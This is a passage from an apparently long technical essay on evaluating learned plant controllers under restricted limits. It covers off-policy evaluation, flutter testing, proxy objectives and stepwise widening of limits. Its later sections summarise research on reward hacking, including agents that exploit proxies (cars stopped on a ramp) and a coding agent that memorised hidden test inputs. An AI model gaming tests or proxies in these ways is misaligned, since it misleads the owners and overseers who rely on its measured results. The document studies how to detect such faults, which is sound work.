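In words, the trial must sometimes take every action that the other policy might take, and take it in the same situations. When this holds, *off-policy evaluation* can estimate how well a policy would do without running it. The simplest method multiplies each recorded result r by a weight and takes the average:

estimate = average of [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

Suppose engineers toss a coin before each batch to choose between 2 units of heat, which earn 5, and 4 units, which lose 5. They want to evaluate a policy that would use 2 units 80 percent of the time and 4 units otherwise. They weight each batch by the policy's probability of choosing that heat divided by the coin's, which gives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for 2-unit batches and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for 4-unit batches. The expected weighted average is ½ × 1.6 × 5 − ½ × 0.4 × 5 = 3, which is what the policy would earn per batch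 on average.

Suppose they want to evaluate a policy that uses 2 units half the time and 8 units the other half. The 2-unit batches get a weight of 1, the 4-unit batches get 0, and the log contains no 8-unit batches to reweight. The estimate is 2.5 per batch, but the true figure is 32.5 in plant A and −17.5 in plant B. The calculation effectively counts every 8-unit batch as zero, so its error equals whatever those batches would have contributed. The average weight reveals the missing coverage. It would be 1 with full support, but here it is 0.5 because the trial covers only half of what the policy does. For a controller that always proposes 8 units, every weight is zero.

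The other common method fits a model to the recorded results and uses it to fill in the missing ones. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) object in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that this rests on a "strong and unverifiable assumption" that the model extrapolates accurately. Methods that combine a model with reweighting also need overlap.

Support can also be missing well inside the limits, because most plant controllers take a single action in each situation and their logs contain no data on the alternatives. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) presents an estimator that can also use cases where the old policy chose different actions in neighbouring situations. If a controller runs one pump when it is below 20 °C outdoors and two when it is warmer, the hours just above and below 20 °C can be used to compare one pump with two. This doesn't help with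 an action that the limits forbid everywhere.

To provide support for a strategy with several steps, a trial must have some chance of following the whole sequence. If the trial takes the planned action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one run in a thousand follows the plan to the end. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) notes that the variance of learning methods based on importance weights grows exponentially with the number of steps.

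### The trial answers a different question

Economists face a similar problem when they evaluate a job-training programme whose participants have little in common with the people who didn't take part. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) propose keeping only people who have comparable counterparts in the other group. They estimate each person's probability of receiving the training, given characteristics such as past earnings, and as a rule of thumb discard anyone whose probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), repeats this advice.

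In one much-studied data set, Crump and colleagues' method discards 2,363 of 2,675 people, which they calculate reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 160,000. But the estimate now describes the average effect of training on the remaining 312 people, rather than on everyone in the data. Crump and colleagues are open about this, as their title suggests. They accept that the result may apply less well to other people in exchange for a more reliable answer about those who remain. They argue, among other defences, that it can be enough to know whether a treatment helps or harms at least some group.

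A restricted trial makes the same exchange before anyone collects data. A claim that the controller cut the office building's electricity bill by 7 percent is therefore incomplete unless it adds that the water was kept at 6 °C or above. The exchange may also be worse here than in the job-training study. People with little overlap need not be those whom the training helps most, but a limit of 6 °C removes exactly the conditions in which storing cold overnight would save money.

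Engineers can also make this exchange by accident when they drop the periods in which the limiter acted and average the rest. In the reactor run with the blocked burst of heat, they would drop one decision and report the average of the other 99 as what the controller earns without restrictions. That average would be far too low, because the block had left the catalyst inactive for all 99.

### What carries over to wider limits

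A restricted trial is a good test of anything that works the same way on both sides of the limit. The table gives examples, with the main exception to each.

| Finding in the trial | With full authority | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reads 2 degrees high | It still reads high | The error may grow outside its calibrated range |
| A valve sticks | It still sticks | A valve that makes small movements freely may stick on large ones |
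| Water takes 60 seconds to travel down a pipe | The delay remains | It shrinks if the water flows faster |
| The software confuses two units of measurement | The error remains until somebody fixes it | Code that runs only beyond the limit stays untested |
| A tank loses heat at a certain rate per degree | The rate stays much the same | Boiling, freezing or a dirty surface changes it |

A restricted trial is more reliable for finding faults that would persist under full authority than for ruling them out. A valve that sticks during the trial is faulty under any limits, but if it doesn't stick, the trial shows only that it works for the movements it made.

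Plant parameters are especially useful because engineers can put them into equations that hold beyond the limit. In the chemical reactor, someone who knew the form of the rate and heat equations could calculate the reaction's constants from the steady states at 290 and 300 K, then predict the jump at about 303 K. But errors of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points in the measured conversions could shift the predicted temperature by about 2 K.

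A restricted trial does not show how valuable the strategy would be under full authority, or provide assurance about hazards beyond the limit. The rest of the plant and the people in the building may also react differently. In the office building, water at 3 °C might make condensation drip from pipes whose insulation was adequate at 6 °C. Tenants arriving in a cold lobby might plug in electric heaters and use up part of the saving. Operators who watched the screen closely during a three-month trial may stop watching once the controller runs permanently. A trial at 6 °C would reveal little or none of this.

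### How strong an assumption does extrapolation need?

To say anything about results beyond the limit, engineers have to assume something about how fast they can change there. Suppose a plant earns 10 an hour at the limit, and each further degree can change this by at most 2 in either direction. Five degrees beyond the limit, earnings may have risen or fallen by as much as 10, so they could be anywhere from 0 to 20. Mathematicians call a cap on the slope a *Lipschitz condition*:

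|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

Here v is the result, x and y are two settings, and L is the steepest slope allowed. Other assumptions narrow the range further. In the table below, the trial has also found that earnings are rising by 1 per degree at the limit.

| Assumption about the region beyond the limit | Possible earnings five degrees out |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| The slope is never steeper than 2 | 0 to 20 |
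| The slope is never steeper than 2, and earnings never fall | 10 to 20 |
| The slope is never steeper than 2, and v is concave | 0 to 15 |
| Earnings continue in a straight line | 15 |

Only the straight line gives a single figure, and it is the strongest claim about a region that nobody has visited.

Khan and colleagues turn the slope condition into a method for off-policy evaluation. They apply it to differences between situations instead of actions, but the reasoning is the same. For a situation without data, each covered situation implies a minimum, equal to its own result minus L times the distance between the two, and a maximum, equal to its result plus that amount. The highest minimum is the lower bound, and the lowest maximum is the upper bound. They prove that these are the tightest bounds the assumption allows. More data from the covered situations make the bounds more accurate,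 but even infinite data would leave a gap between them.

The data can show that a chosen L is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough beyond the limit. Even showing that L is too small may take many observations. In one test based on yeast data, the fitted results stayed within a slope of 2 in every sample of 1,000 observations, but in only 11 percent of samples of 10,000. A very cautious L can be too large to be useful. With L set to 5 in that test, two cases that differed by 0.2 on a single measurement could have had completely opposite results, so neither put any bound on the other.

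Engineers can also start from the decision and work out what they would have to assume to justify it. If the old controller earns 8 an hour, the new one is sure to match it five degrees beyond the limit only if its earnings fall by no more than 0.4 per degree. Earnings rose by 1 per degree in the trial, so the engineers would have to assume that any decline beyond the limit is less than half as steep. One degree beyond the limit, earnings could fall by as much as 2 per degree and still match the old controller's, so a smaller step needs a much weaker assumption. Even the weaker assumption can fail at a threshold, such as the one just above 303 K in the chemical reactor.

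### Flutter testing

Aircraft engineers have been extrapolating beyond tested conditions since the 1930s. Above a certain speed, the air can feed energy into a vibration of an aircraft's wings or tail, so that the vibration grows instead of dying away and often breaks the structure. Engineers want to know the speed at which this *flutter* starts without reaching it.

*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case of flutter to a British bomber in 1916. Early test crews flew an aircraft to its maximum speed to show that it was stable. Von Schlippe introduced the first formal flutter test in Germany in 1935. He shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies at gradually increasing airspeeds and plotted how strongly it responded, expecting the response to rise sharply near the flutter speed. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers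 JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because of poor shaking and recording equipment.

Later engineers measured *damping*, the rate at which a vibration dies away after a knock. Flutter starts when the damping of one vibration reaches zero, so they plotted damping against speed and extended the trend to the next test speed. Kehoe calls this practice questionable, because the trend may not be a straight line and a few knots can separate a stable aircraft from an unstable one. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, a 1958 symposium paper, reports one case in which the trend predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible.

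In the successful cases Kehoe describes, damping changed gradually. On a KC-135 with winglets, it fell steadily until the team judged it unsafe to continue. On an F-16 carrying a particular set of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight-line extrapolation closely predicted the onset of instability. The team could check that prediction because the aircraft's oscillations stayed limited in size, which made it safe to fly to the point of zero damping. Engineers can rarely check a prediction of sudden, destructive flutter, and Kehoe doubts that the usual methods would give enough warning of it.

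Flight tests have also missed flutter at speeds they covered because nothing shook the aircraft hard enough. In 1986, a Transavia PL12/T-400 passed flutter tests in which the only disturbances were control-surface movements and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. A controller trial run only during a mild season has the same weakness.

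### A margin based on the physics of the wing

In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed extrapolating a different quantity. They considered the common kind of flutter in which two vibrations, typically a bending and a twisting of the wing, reinforce each other. Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, explains the method. Engineers measure the frequency ω and the decay rate d of both vibrations. With c = ω² + d² for each one, their *flutter margin* can be written as

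F = d₁d₂ · { [(c₂ − c₁)/(d₁ + d₂)]² + 4(d₁c₂ + d₂c₁)/(d₁ + d₂) }

The formula comes from Routh's criterion, a general test of whether a system's oscillations die away. F is positive while both vibrations decay and reaches zero when either stops decaying. Damping also reaches zero at that point, but F approaches zero more predictably. Under a simple model of the airflow, the equations of motion imply that F is a quadratic function of *dynamic pressure*, which rises with air density and the square of speed. In practice, the curve is often close to a straight line.

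The table shows an idealised wing. Both vibrations initially decay at a rate of 2 per second, and rising pressure brings their frequencies together. The sum of c₁ and c₂ stays constant, and the square of the difference between them falls linearly.

| Dynamic pressure (arbitrary units) | Frequencies (Hz) | Lower decay rate (per second) | Flutter margin (share of starting value) |
|---|---|---|---|
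| 0 | 10.1 and 20.1 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 50 | 12.1 and 19.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 80 | 13.6 and 17.9 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 90 | 14.3 and 17.4 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 100 | both 15.9 | 2.0 | 0.4% |
| 100.4 | both 15.9 | 0.1 | 0.04% |

The decay rate shows no sign of approaching flutter up to a pressure of 100, but the wing flutters just above 100.4. A straight line through the first two flutter margins reaches zero at the pressure where flutter begins.

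Real wings behave less simply, but Bennett found a similar contrast in calculations for a wind-tunnel model. At 0.6 times the speed of sound, the damping curve changed direction between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot, before the wing became unstable. The flutter margin followed a nearly straight line from 80 pounds per square foot upwards.

The method needs good measurements of both vibrations, but one of them usually becomes heavily damped near flutter, which makes it hard to measure. A simplified version that uses only the frequencies would have overestimated the flutter pressure by 30 percent at 0.9 times the speed of sound. When Bennett replaced some of the calculated values with measured ones, the points below 80 pounds per square foot were too scattered to use for prediction. Bennett also mentions a case from another study in which the margin curved sharply near flutter, possibly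 because more than two vibrations were involved.

Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, compared five methods on a 1.5-foot (46 cm) wing that an F-15 carried through 21 test points until it fluttered destructively at about 460 knots. The wing's damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots. Below that speed, the four methods that relied on flight data alone gave scattered predictions and sometimes no valid speed. These included the flutter margin, whose basis in physics did not make up for poor measurements. Above 350 knots, all four converged on the correct flutter speed, and the flutter margin and the extrapolation of damping did particularly well.

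The fifth method, the *flutterometer*, combines flight data with a theoretical model of the wing. It uses the data to calculate how far the model could be wrong, then predicts the lowest flutter speed consistent with that error. Its predictions were reasonable and on the safe side from the first test points, but they did not get closer to 460 knots as the wing flew faster. Lind suggests relying on it at low speeds and on the other methods closer to flutter. Even with good predictions, engineers keep a 15 percent margin where damping trends suggest flutter may be near, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs.

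Results from a restricted trial are harder to extrapolate for a learned controller than for a wing. A wing has the same structure at 300 knots as at 400, so measurements of its vibration at the lower speed are evidence about its behavior at the higher one. A learned controller may switch to a different strategy as soon as its limits widen, and its earlier results then describe a strategy it no longer uses.

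## Can a restricted trial reveal that the controller has the wrong objective?

Even a controller that predicts its plant perfectly can do harm outside its restricted envelope if it has the wrong goal. Owners usually want several things, such as cheap output, a long-lived plant and satisfied customers, and some of these are hard to measure. Engineers therefore give the controller a *proxy objective*, a measurable substitute for what the owners want. Inside a narrow envelope, the proxy and the real objective may lead to the same actions.

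### How two objectives can agree up to a limit

The pump in the earlier example earns 12x − x² euros an hour at a flow of x cubic metres a minute. Suppose that above a flow of 4, grit in the water wears away the pipe, which costs 10 euros an hour for each extra cubic metre a minute. The pipe has no wear sensor, so the controller's proxy is earnings alone.

| Flow | Earnings (the proxy) | Cost of wear | Real profit |
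|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 36 | 20 | 16 |

If the operators cap the flow at 4, a controller that maximises earnings and one that maximises real profit both run the pump at 4 all day. With full authority, the first moves to 6 and halves the owner's profit, while the second stays at 4. Whoever set the cap years ago may have chosen 4 because of the wear, after seeing a pipe fail.

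The two controllers will behave the same way in the trial if their objectives have the same best permitted action, even if the objectives give different scores. Suppose wear instead costs 3 euros an hour for each cubic metre per minute of flow, including below the cap. Real profit is then 9x − x², which peaks at a flow of 4.5, so both controllers still choose 4 under the cap. The accounts show a profit of 32 euros an hour, but the owner makes 20. Inspecting the pipe during the trial would reveal this kind of omission, but not wear that begins only above the cap.

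A time limit can hide a faulty objective in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage with a negative reward to reach a valuable one. In a version with round numbers, the agent waits for 98 steps on average, spends one step on preparation with a reward of −1, and finishes with a step that has a reward of 100. Each cycle takes about 100 steps, so the average reward is about 0.99 per step.

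Suppose an engineer, to help the controller learn, writes a proxy objective that scores each step of preparation as 5 instead of −1. On the proxy, going through the whole cycle averages 1.05 per step, but staying in preparation scores 5 per step. The controller therefore stays in preparation, which scores −1 per step on the owner's actual objective. If a trial allows only one step of preparation at a time, the same controller completes every cycle and shows no sign of the fault.

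### How much a pass is worth

Suppose engineers think a controller's objective is equally likely to be sound or faulty. They expect a controller with a sound objective to pass the trial with probability 0.95, and one with a faulty objective to pass with probability 0.93. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the objective is sound after a pass is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.93) ≈ 0.505

The pass raised their probability that the controller has the right objective from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. A failure would be slightly more informative, lowering it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.07), or about 42 percent. They would need 139 independent passes to reach 95 percent. Repeating the same trial doesn't provide independent passes, because a faulty controller that passes once under these limits will probably pass again for the same reason.

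A pass is much better evidence of competence than of a sound objective. Suppose a controller is equally likely to be capable with a sound objective, capable with a faulty objective, or incompetent, and that an incompetent one passes with probability 0.3. After a pass, the probabilities are about 44, 43 and 14 percent. Incompetence is much less likely than before, but the probability of a capable controller with a faulty objective has risen from 33 to 43 percent.

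### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on faulty objectives. They trained agents on nine proxies in four simulated environments, then scored them on the objective each proxy stood for. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent does well on the proxy but badly on the real objective.

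| Environment | What the agent controlled | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Acceleration of self-driving cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid-19 response | Strictness of social distancing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Riverraid*, an Atari game | A plane's movement and shooting | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy road. The real objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the average commute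 became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Pan and colleagues then varied the amount of training, the quality of the agent's information, and the precision of its actions. With more training on *Riverraid*, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy and then fell. In the Covid simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward, which also counted political cost, fell slightly. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a step size. As the steps became finer, the proxy stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

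Finer steps and wider limits both give an agent more policies to choose from. For example, finer steps could give the Darmstadt heating controller continuous setpoints instead of two fixed ones. But finer steps add settings between existing ones, so engineers can often judge their effects from the settings on either side, while wider limits add settings outside the range the controller has used. The traffic experiment therefore supports the general idea that more options can expose a bad proxy, but it did not test a limit on how hard the cars could brake or accelerate.

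The larger traffic networks stopped the cars, although they operated under the same rules as the smaller ones. Plant engineers who upgrade a controller's model may therefore need to repeat the trial, even if they don't change the controller's limits.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the real objective were strongly correlated in most of their cases, even in the trained agents that exploited the proxy, so a high correlation gave little protection. It is also debatable which objective is the real one. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment costs more overall only if it uses over 4,200 extra units for each visit it avoids.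 Even then, many patients would prefer it if they could afford it.

### Later replications and challenges

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of these environments. For diabetes, they swapped the true objective and the proxy, so that health was the true objective and the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. They compared agents that optimised a faulty proxy freely with agents that were also penalised for departing from an ordinary *base policy*. One penalty applied to differences in the agent's actions, and another to differences in how often it visited each combination of state and action. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better.

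| | Traffic (thousands) | Covid-19 | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, kept close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, kept close in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All three proxies caused great harm without a penalty but did some good when the penalty covered both states and actions. This confirms that faulty proxies can cause large losses, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the losses appear suddenly as networks grow. They also chose each penalty's strength by checking the true reward, which plant owners often can't measure.

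Keeping actions close to normal did not help in the Covid and diabetes tasks. In the diabetes simulation, an agent could give slightly less insulin than usual at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A plant's limits on individual commands could fail in the same way if many small permitted changes add up to an unusual state.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

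true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true objective may have got worse. If the new policy reaches a state-action pair that the base policy never visited, the theorem gives no bound.

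A more recent result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger.

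The conflict is partly about measurement. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together. Some agents did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap also grew with the size of the task, from at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines to as much as 100 points for programs over 25,000. More capability can evidently help an agent meet the real objective as well as exploit the proxy.

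*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that returned to reward hacking during training when correct solutions earned them too little. They returned sooner when fewer correct solutions counted in each training step. If plant controllers behave similarly, tight limits that remove a learning controller's legitimate ways to improve could encourage it to exploit a faulty meter. Engineers might then reject a controller that would have behaved well under looser limits.

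### A theorem about capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine what happens when an agent maximises an imperfect proxy that judges only outcomes. They compare the agent's performance with two benchmarks. The first, the *contemporary value*, is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which they treat as the state of affairs before anyone deploys the AI. The second is the result of a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be much worse, because the uninformed policy achieves little while the capable agent can change the world drastically. Performance below a chosen threshold V between the two benchmarks counts as catastrophic.

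Their first theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. To stay at or above the threshold, its proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the real objective:

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the second benchmark plus half its standard deviation. The value of p is the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about a specific outcome, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest.

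With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs about 290 gigabytes of information if p is one in a trillion, but 290 kilobytes if p is one in a million. The catastrophe therefore depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. Marklund and colleagues argue that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the information needed to pick out a *safe* outcome depends on the rarity of safe outcomes, not the length of their descriptions. If one in a hundred were safe, about 7 bits would be enough.

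The assumptions also fit a simple plant badly. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats each group as independent of the rest. A pump owner who learns that a flow of 5 damages the pipe can guess that 7 will too. The owner can also hold the pump near almost any flow, so p is close to 1 if all runs at about the same flow count as one outcome. The theorem then requires only about 2.3 bits. It also assumes that the designer's wishes are independent of what the agent can achieve and that the objective stays fixed. It therefore does not cover operators who can correct the objective after seeing the first damaged pipe, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend continued learning of human preferences.

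Their other main result, *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent with limited optimisation. The agent starts with equal probabilities on all the policies that look best to somebody with no information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λs), where s is the policy's expected proxy score and λ measures the pressure to optimise, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on the number of bits in a proxy, however low, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better result than the contemporary value. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

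The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the true objective and adding random noise. A little optimisation helps because the noise favours no policy on average, while the small remaining signal favours the better ones. This shows that a useful imperfect proxy exists, but not that every imperfect proxy is useful. A proxy that always leaves out wear has a systematic error instead of random noise.

The pump nevertheless follows the same pattern. Suppose wear begins above a flow of 4, and the controller starts by choosing at random among whole-number flows from 0 to 6. The table shows what happens as the controller puts more weight on high-earning flows.

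| Optimisation pressure λ | Average earnings (the proxy) | Average real profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| 0.05 | 29.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | 34.0 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| Unlimited | 36.0 | 16.0 |

Moderate optimisation beats choosing at random, and unlimited optimisation does worse. A hard cap on flow at 4 works better still, because it removes exactly the flows where the proxy is wrong. Under the cap, the faulty controller earns its owner 32 euros an hour, as much as a controller with the right objective would, and the owner could reasonably keep the cap for good. But because both objectives lead to the same flow under the cap, this profit is almost no evidence that the controller has the right objective.

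### What blocked actions can reveal

The limiter's log may contain better evidence. If the limiter clips commands, the pump runs at a flow of 4 under either controller, but the controller that ignores wear proposes 6 and the one that accounts for it proposes 4. An engineer can see this difference by comparing the proposed policy with the executed policy, without running the pump any faster.

Masking removes this evidence, and retraining under the limits or penalising corrections can remove it too, because both controllers then propose 4. Engineers who want to use the log should record the original, unmasked controller's proposals before training it to avoid the limiter. The log also covers only the states the trial reaches, so it may show the first step of a long plan but none of the later ones.

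A proposal of 6 doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, since 6 is the best flow for a pump without the wear problem. The controller might also have the right objective but a model that fails to predict wear. Recording the controller's predicted results along with its proposals helps engineers investigate. If it predicts earnings of 36 and has no figure for pipe damage, they know to find out why the damage is missing.

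Pan and colleagues tested a related method of detecting bad policies from their actions. In each state an unknown policy reached, they compared its action with what a trusted policy, one that humans had judged acceptable, would have done. They scored each detector by how often it gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 percent. A detector based on the average difference scored 89 percent on one traffic task but 45 percent on the Covid task. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88 percent on the Covid task but 57 percent on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

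Plant engineers could use the old controller as the trusted policy, but a good new strategy may differ greatly from the old one. In the office building, a plan to store cold overnight would set off the same alarm as a plan that would leave the tenants too cold. The comparison is most useful for finding proposals that need explaining, and someone who understands the plant still has to judge them.

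### Tests on which the objectives disagree

Engineers can also look for conditions inside the limits where a sound controller and a faulty one would act differently. Suppose the pump can feed an older pipe, in which wear begins at a flow of 3 instead of 4 and costs the same 10 euros for each extra cubic metre a minute. A flow of 3 then makes a real profit of 27, and a flow of 4 makes 22. If both controllers have data on which pipe is in use and how it wears, the sound one reduces the flow to 3, while the faulty one stays at 4 because its objective doesn't account for wear.

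A test that a sound controller usually passes and a faulty one usually fails provides far more evidence than a longer run under ordinary conditions. If a sound controller passes 95 percent of the time and a faulty one 20 percent, a pass raises the probability that the controller is sound from 50 percent to about 83 percent.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two objectives *unhackable* if no change of policy improves one while making the other worse. An objective is trivial if it is indifferent between all policies. The paper proves that, over all the policies in an environment, two nontrivial objectives are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order. The theorem also applies to an envelope if engineers treat the permitted states and actions as an environment of their own. Any two nontrivial objectives then either rank all the permitted policies in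 the same order or rank at least one pair in opposite orders. This is a theoretical reason to expect that such pairs often exist within an envelope.

The pump whose pipe wears at every flow has such a pair. Running at 4 half the time and stopping the other half earns an average of 16 euros an hour, while running steadily at 1.5 earns 15.75. After subtracting the cost of wear, the real profit is 10 euros an hour for the first option and 11.25 for the second. If engineers allow only these two options, a controller that maximises earnings picks the first and one that maximises real profit picks the second. Both options stay within the cap, and neither controller would have chosen either of them in an ordinary trial.

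The guarantee is weaker for a controller that can only choose from a fixed list of policies. According to a corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a finite set of policies generally allows a proxy that differs from the real objective but never reverses the real objective's ranking of any two policies. For example, the proxy might score two policies equally when the owner prefers one.

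To design these tests, engineers need some idea of what the proxy leaves out. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests in *SpecBench* suggest where to look when engineers have no specific suspicion. The tests add no new requirements and only combine features that the specification already asked for. A cooling trial could similarly combine cheap electricity, humid weather and a full building, each of which the controller may have handled well on its own. However, if the pipe wears only above a flow of 4, the two controllers will choose the same flows under the cap in any combination of conditions that leaves that threshold unchanged.

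## How can a strategy that needs wider limits be tested?

If the pump's pipe wears only at flows above 4, engineers have to test a pipe above 4 to detect the wear. They could use the plant's own pipe, a cheap spare or a simulated one, and they could raise the flow gradually or run at the higher flow only briefly. Which of these options is worth trying depends on why the flow is capped.

### Finding out what each limit is for

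To find the limits a strategy needs to cross, engineers can run the controller in a simulator that enforces only the known physical limits, or read the log of the controller's blocked proposals. For each limit, they then ask what hazard it was set to prevent and how close it is to the point where harm would occur. For the plan to store cold in the office building overnight, the answers might look like this.

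| Limit the plan crosses | What the engineers find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Water no colder than 6 °C | The chiller's manual allows 3 °C, and nobody knows who chose 6 | Customary for the chiller, but cold pipes may drip, so check the insulation |
| Chiller off from midnight to five | A neighbour once complained about the noise | Customary, and a quieter fan might remove the problem |
| At most four chiller starts a day | The motor overheats if it starts more often | Physical, so the plan has to change |

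Operating records can show that a limit is customary, as with some of the constraints on Luo and colleagues' chiller plant. The manufacturer's documents can also help, as with the three-hour runs in Darmstadt. A gap in the records is much weaker evidence that a limit is customary. The pump's cap of 4 may exist because a pipe failed years ago, even if nobody remembers the reason.

Oh and colleagues suggest the tidier approach of writing down the failure states first and building the limiter from them. The same limiter then works with any controller, as long as the plant and the failure states stay the same, so it can be reused if this strategy turns out badly. However, the exact calculation becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables, so most plants will need an approximation.

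Sometimes the review makes a trial unnecessary. A strategy that depends on crossing a physical limit should be rejected without one. If the plant has run beyond a customary limit before, its old records may already show what happens there.

### Widening the envelope in steps

Test pilots approach a new aircraft's top speed in small steps. After each step they compare the result with a prediction and continue only if the two agree, as in the flutter tests. Plant engineers can do the same if, before each step, they write down what they expect, what result would make them stop, and how they would return to the previous conditions.

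The restricted trial of the chemical reactor capped the coolant at 300 K. Engineers could raise the cap one degree at a time, each time predicting that conversion will rise by as much as it did over the previous degree. They could also change the coolant temperature slightly and measure how long the disturbance takes to halve. The reactor's equations give these results.

| Coolant | Predicted conversion | Actual conversion | Time for a disturbance to halve |
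|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | – | 12.3% | 40 s |
| 301 K | 13.7% | 14.0% | 45 s |
| 302 K | 15.8% | 16.5% | 56 s |
| 303 K | 19.0% | 21.3% | 99 s |

Suppose they stop if a prediction misses by more than one percentage point, or if disturbances take more than twice as long to halve as they did at 300 K. Both conditions would stop them at 303 K, about 0.2 degrees before the cold steady state disappears. If they had gone straight from 302 K to 304 K, neither condition would have stopped them, and the tank would have reached about 470 K within four minutes. A safe step has to be smaller than the distance to the hazard, which nobody knows beforehand. The way back also has to take effect before such a spike.

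The stopping rule should depend on whether results match the model's predictions, not on whether profit falls. In the batch plant, the loss per batch rises from 5 at 4 units of heat to 10, 15 and 20 at 5, 6 and 7 units. The controller's model predicts exactly these larger losses, so they are no reason to doubt it. A team that stopped when profit fell would never reach the profit of 60 per batch at 8 units.

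Widening the limits in steps fails when the intermediate versions of a strategy are more dangerous than the full one. In the reactor, a gradual approach would mean operating between about 303.2 and 306.2 K, where the temperature swings violently unless a controller steadies it, before reaching the calmer range above.

### Small changes in a running plant

Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that a factory should produce information about how to improve its product as well as the product. Box worked at Imperial Chemical Industries, where a shortage of technical staff was holding up improvements, and wanted the plant's workers to run the experiments during normal production. The workers change a few settings slightly, repeat the same changes until the averages are clear, and move the plant towards the settings that worked best. A textbook chapter, also called *Evolutionary Operation*,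 explains that the changes have to be very small so that they don't disrupt production and, ideally, don't spoil more of the product.

The effects of small changes take a long time to measure. Suppose the pump runs at a flow of 3 and the workers alternate between 2.8 and 3.2. The higher flow earns 2.40 euros an hour more. If hourly earnings vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10 euros, the workers need about 139 hours at each flow before the difference is twice its standard error. Alternating between 2.6 and 3.4 doubles the difference and cuts the time to about 35 hours at each flow.

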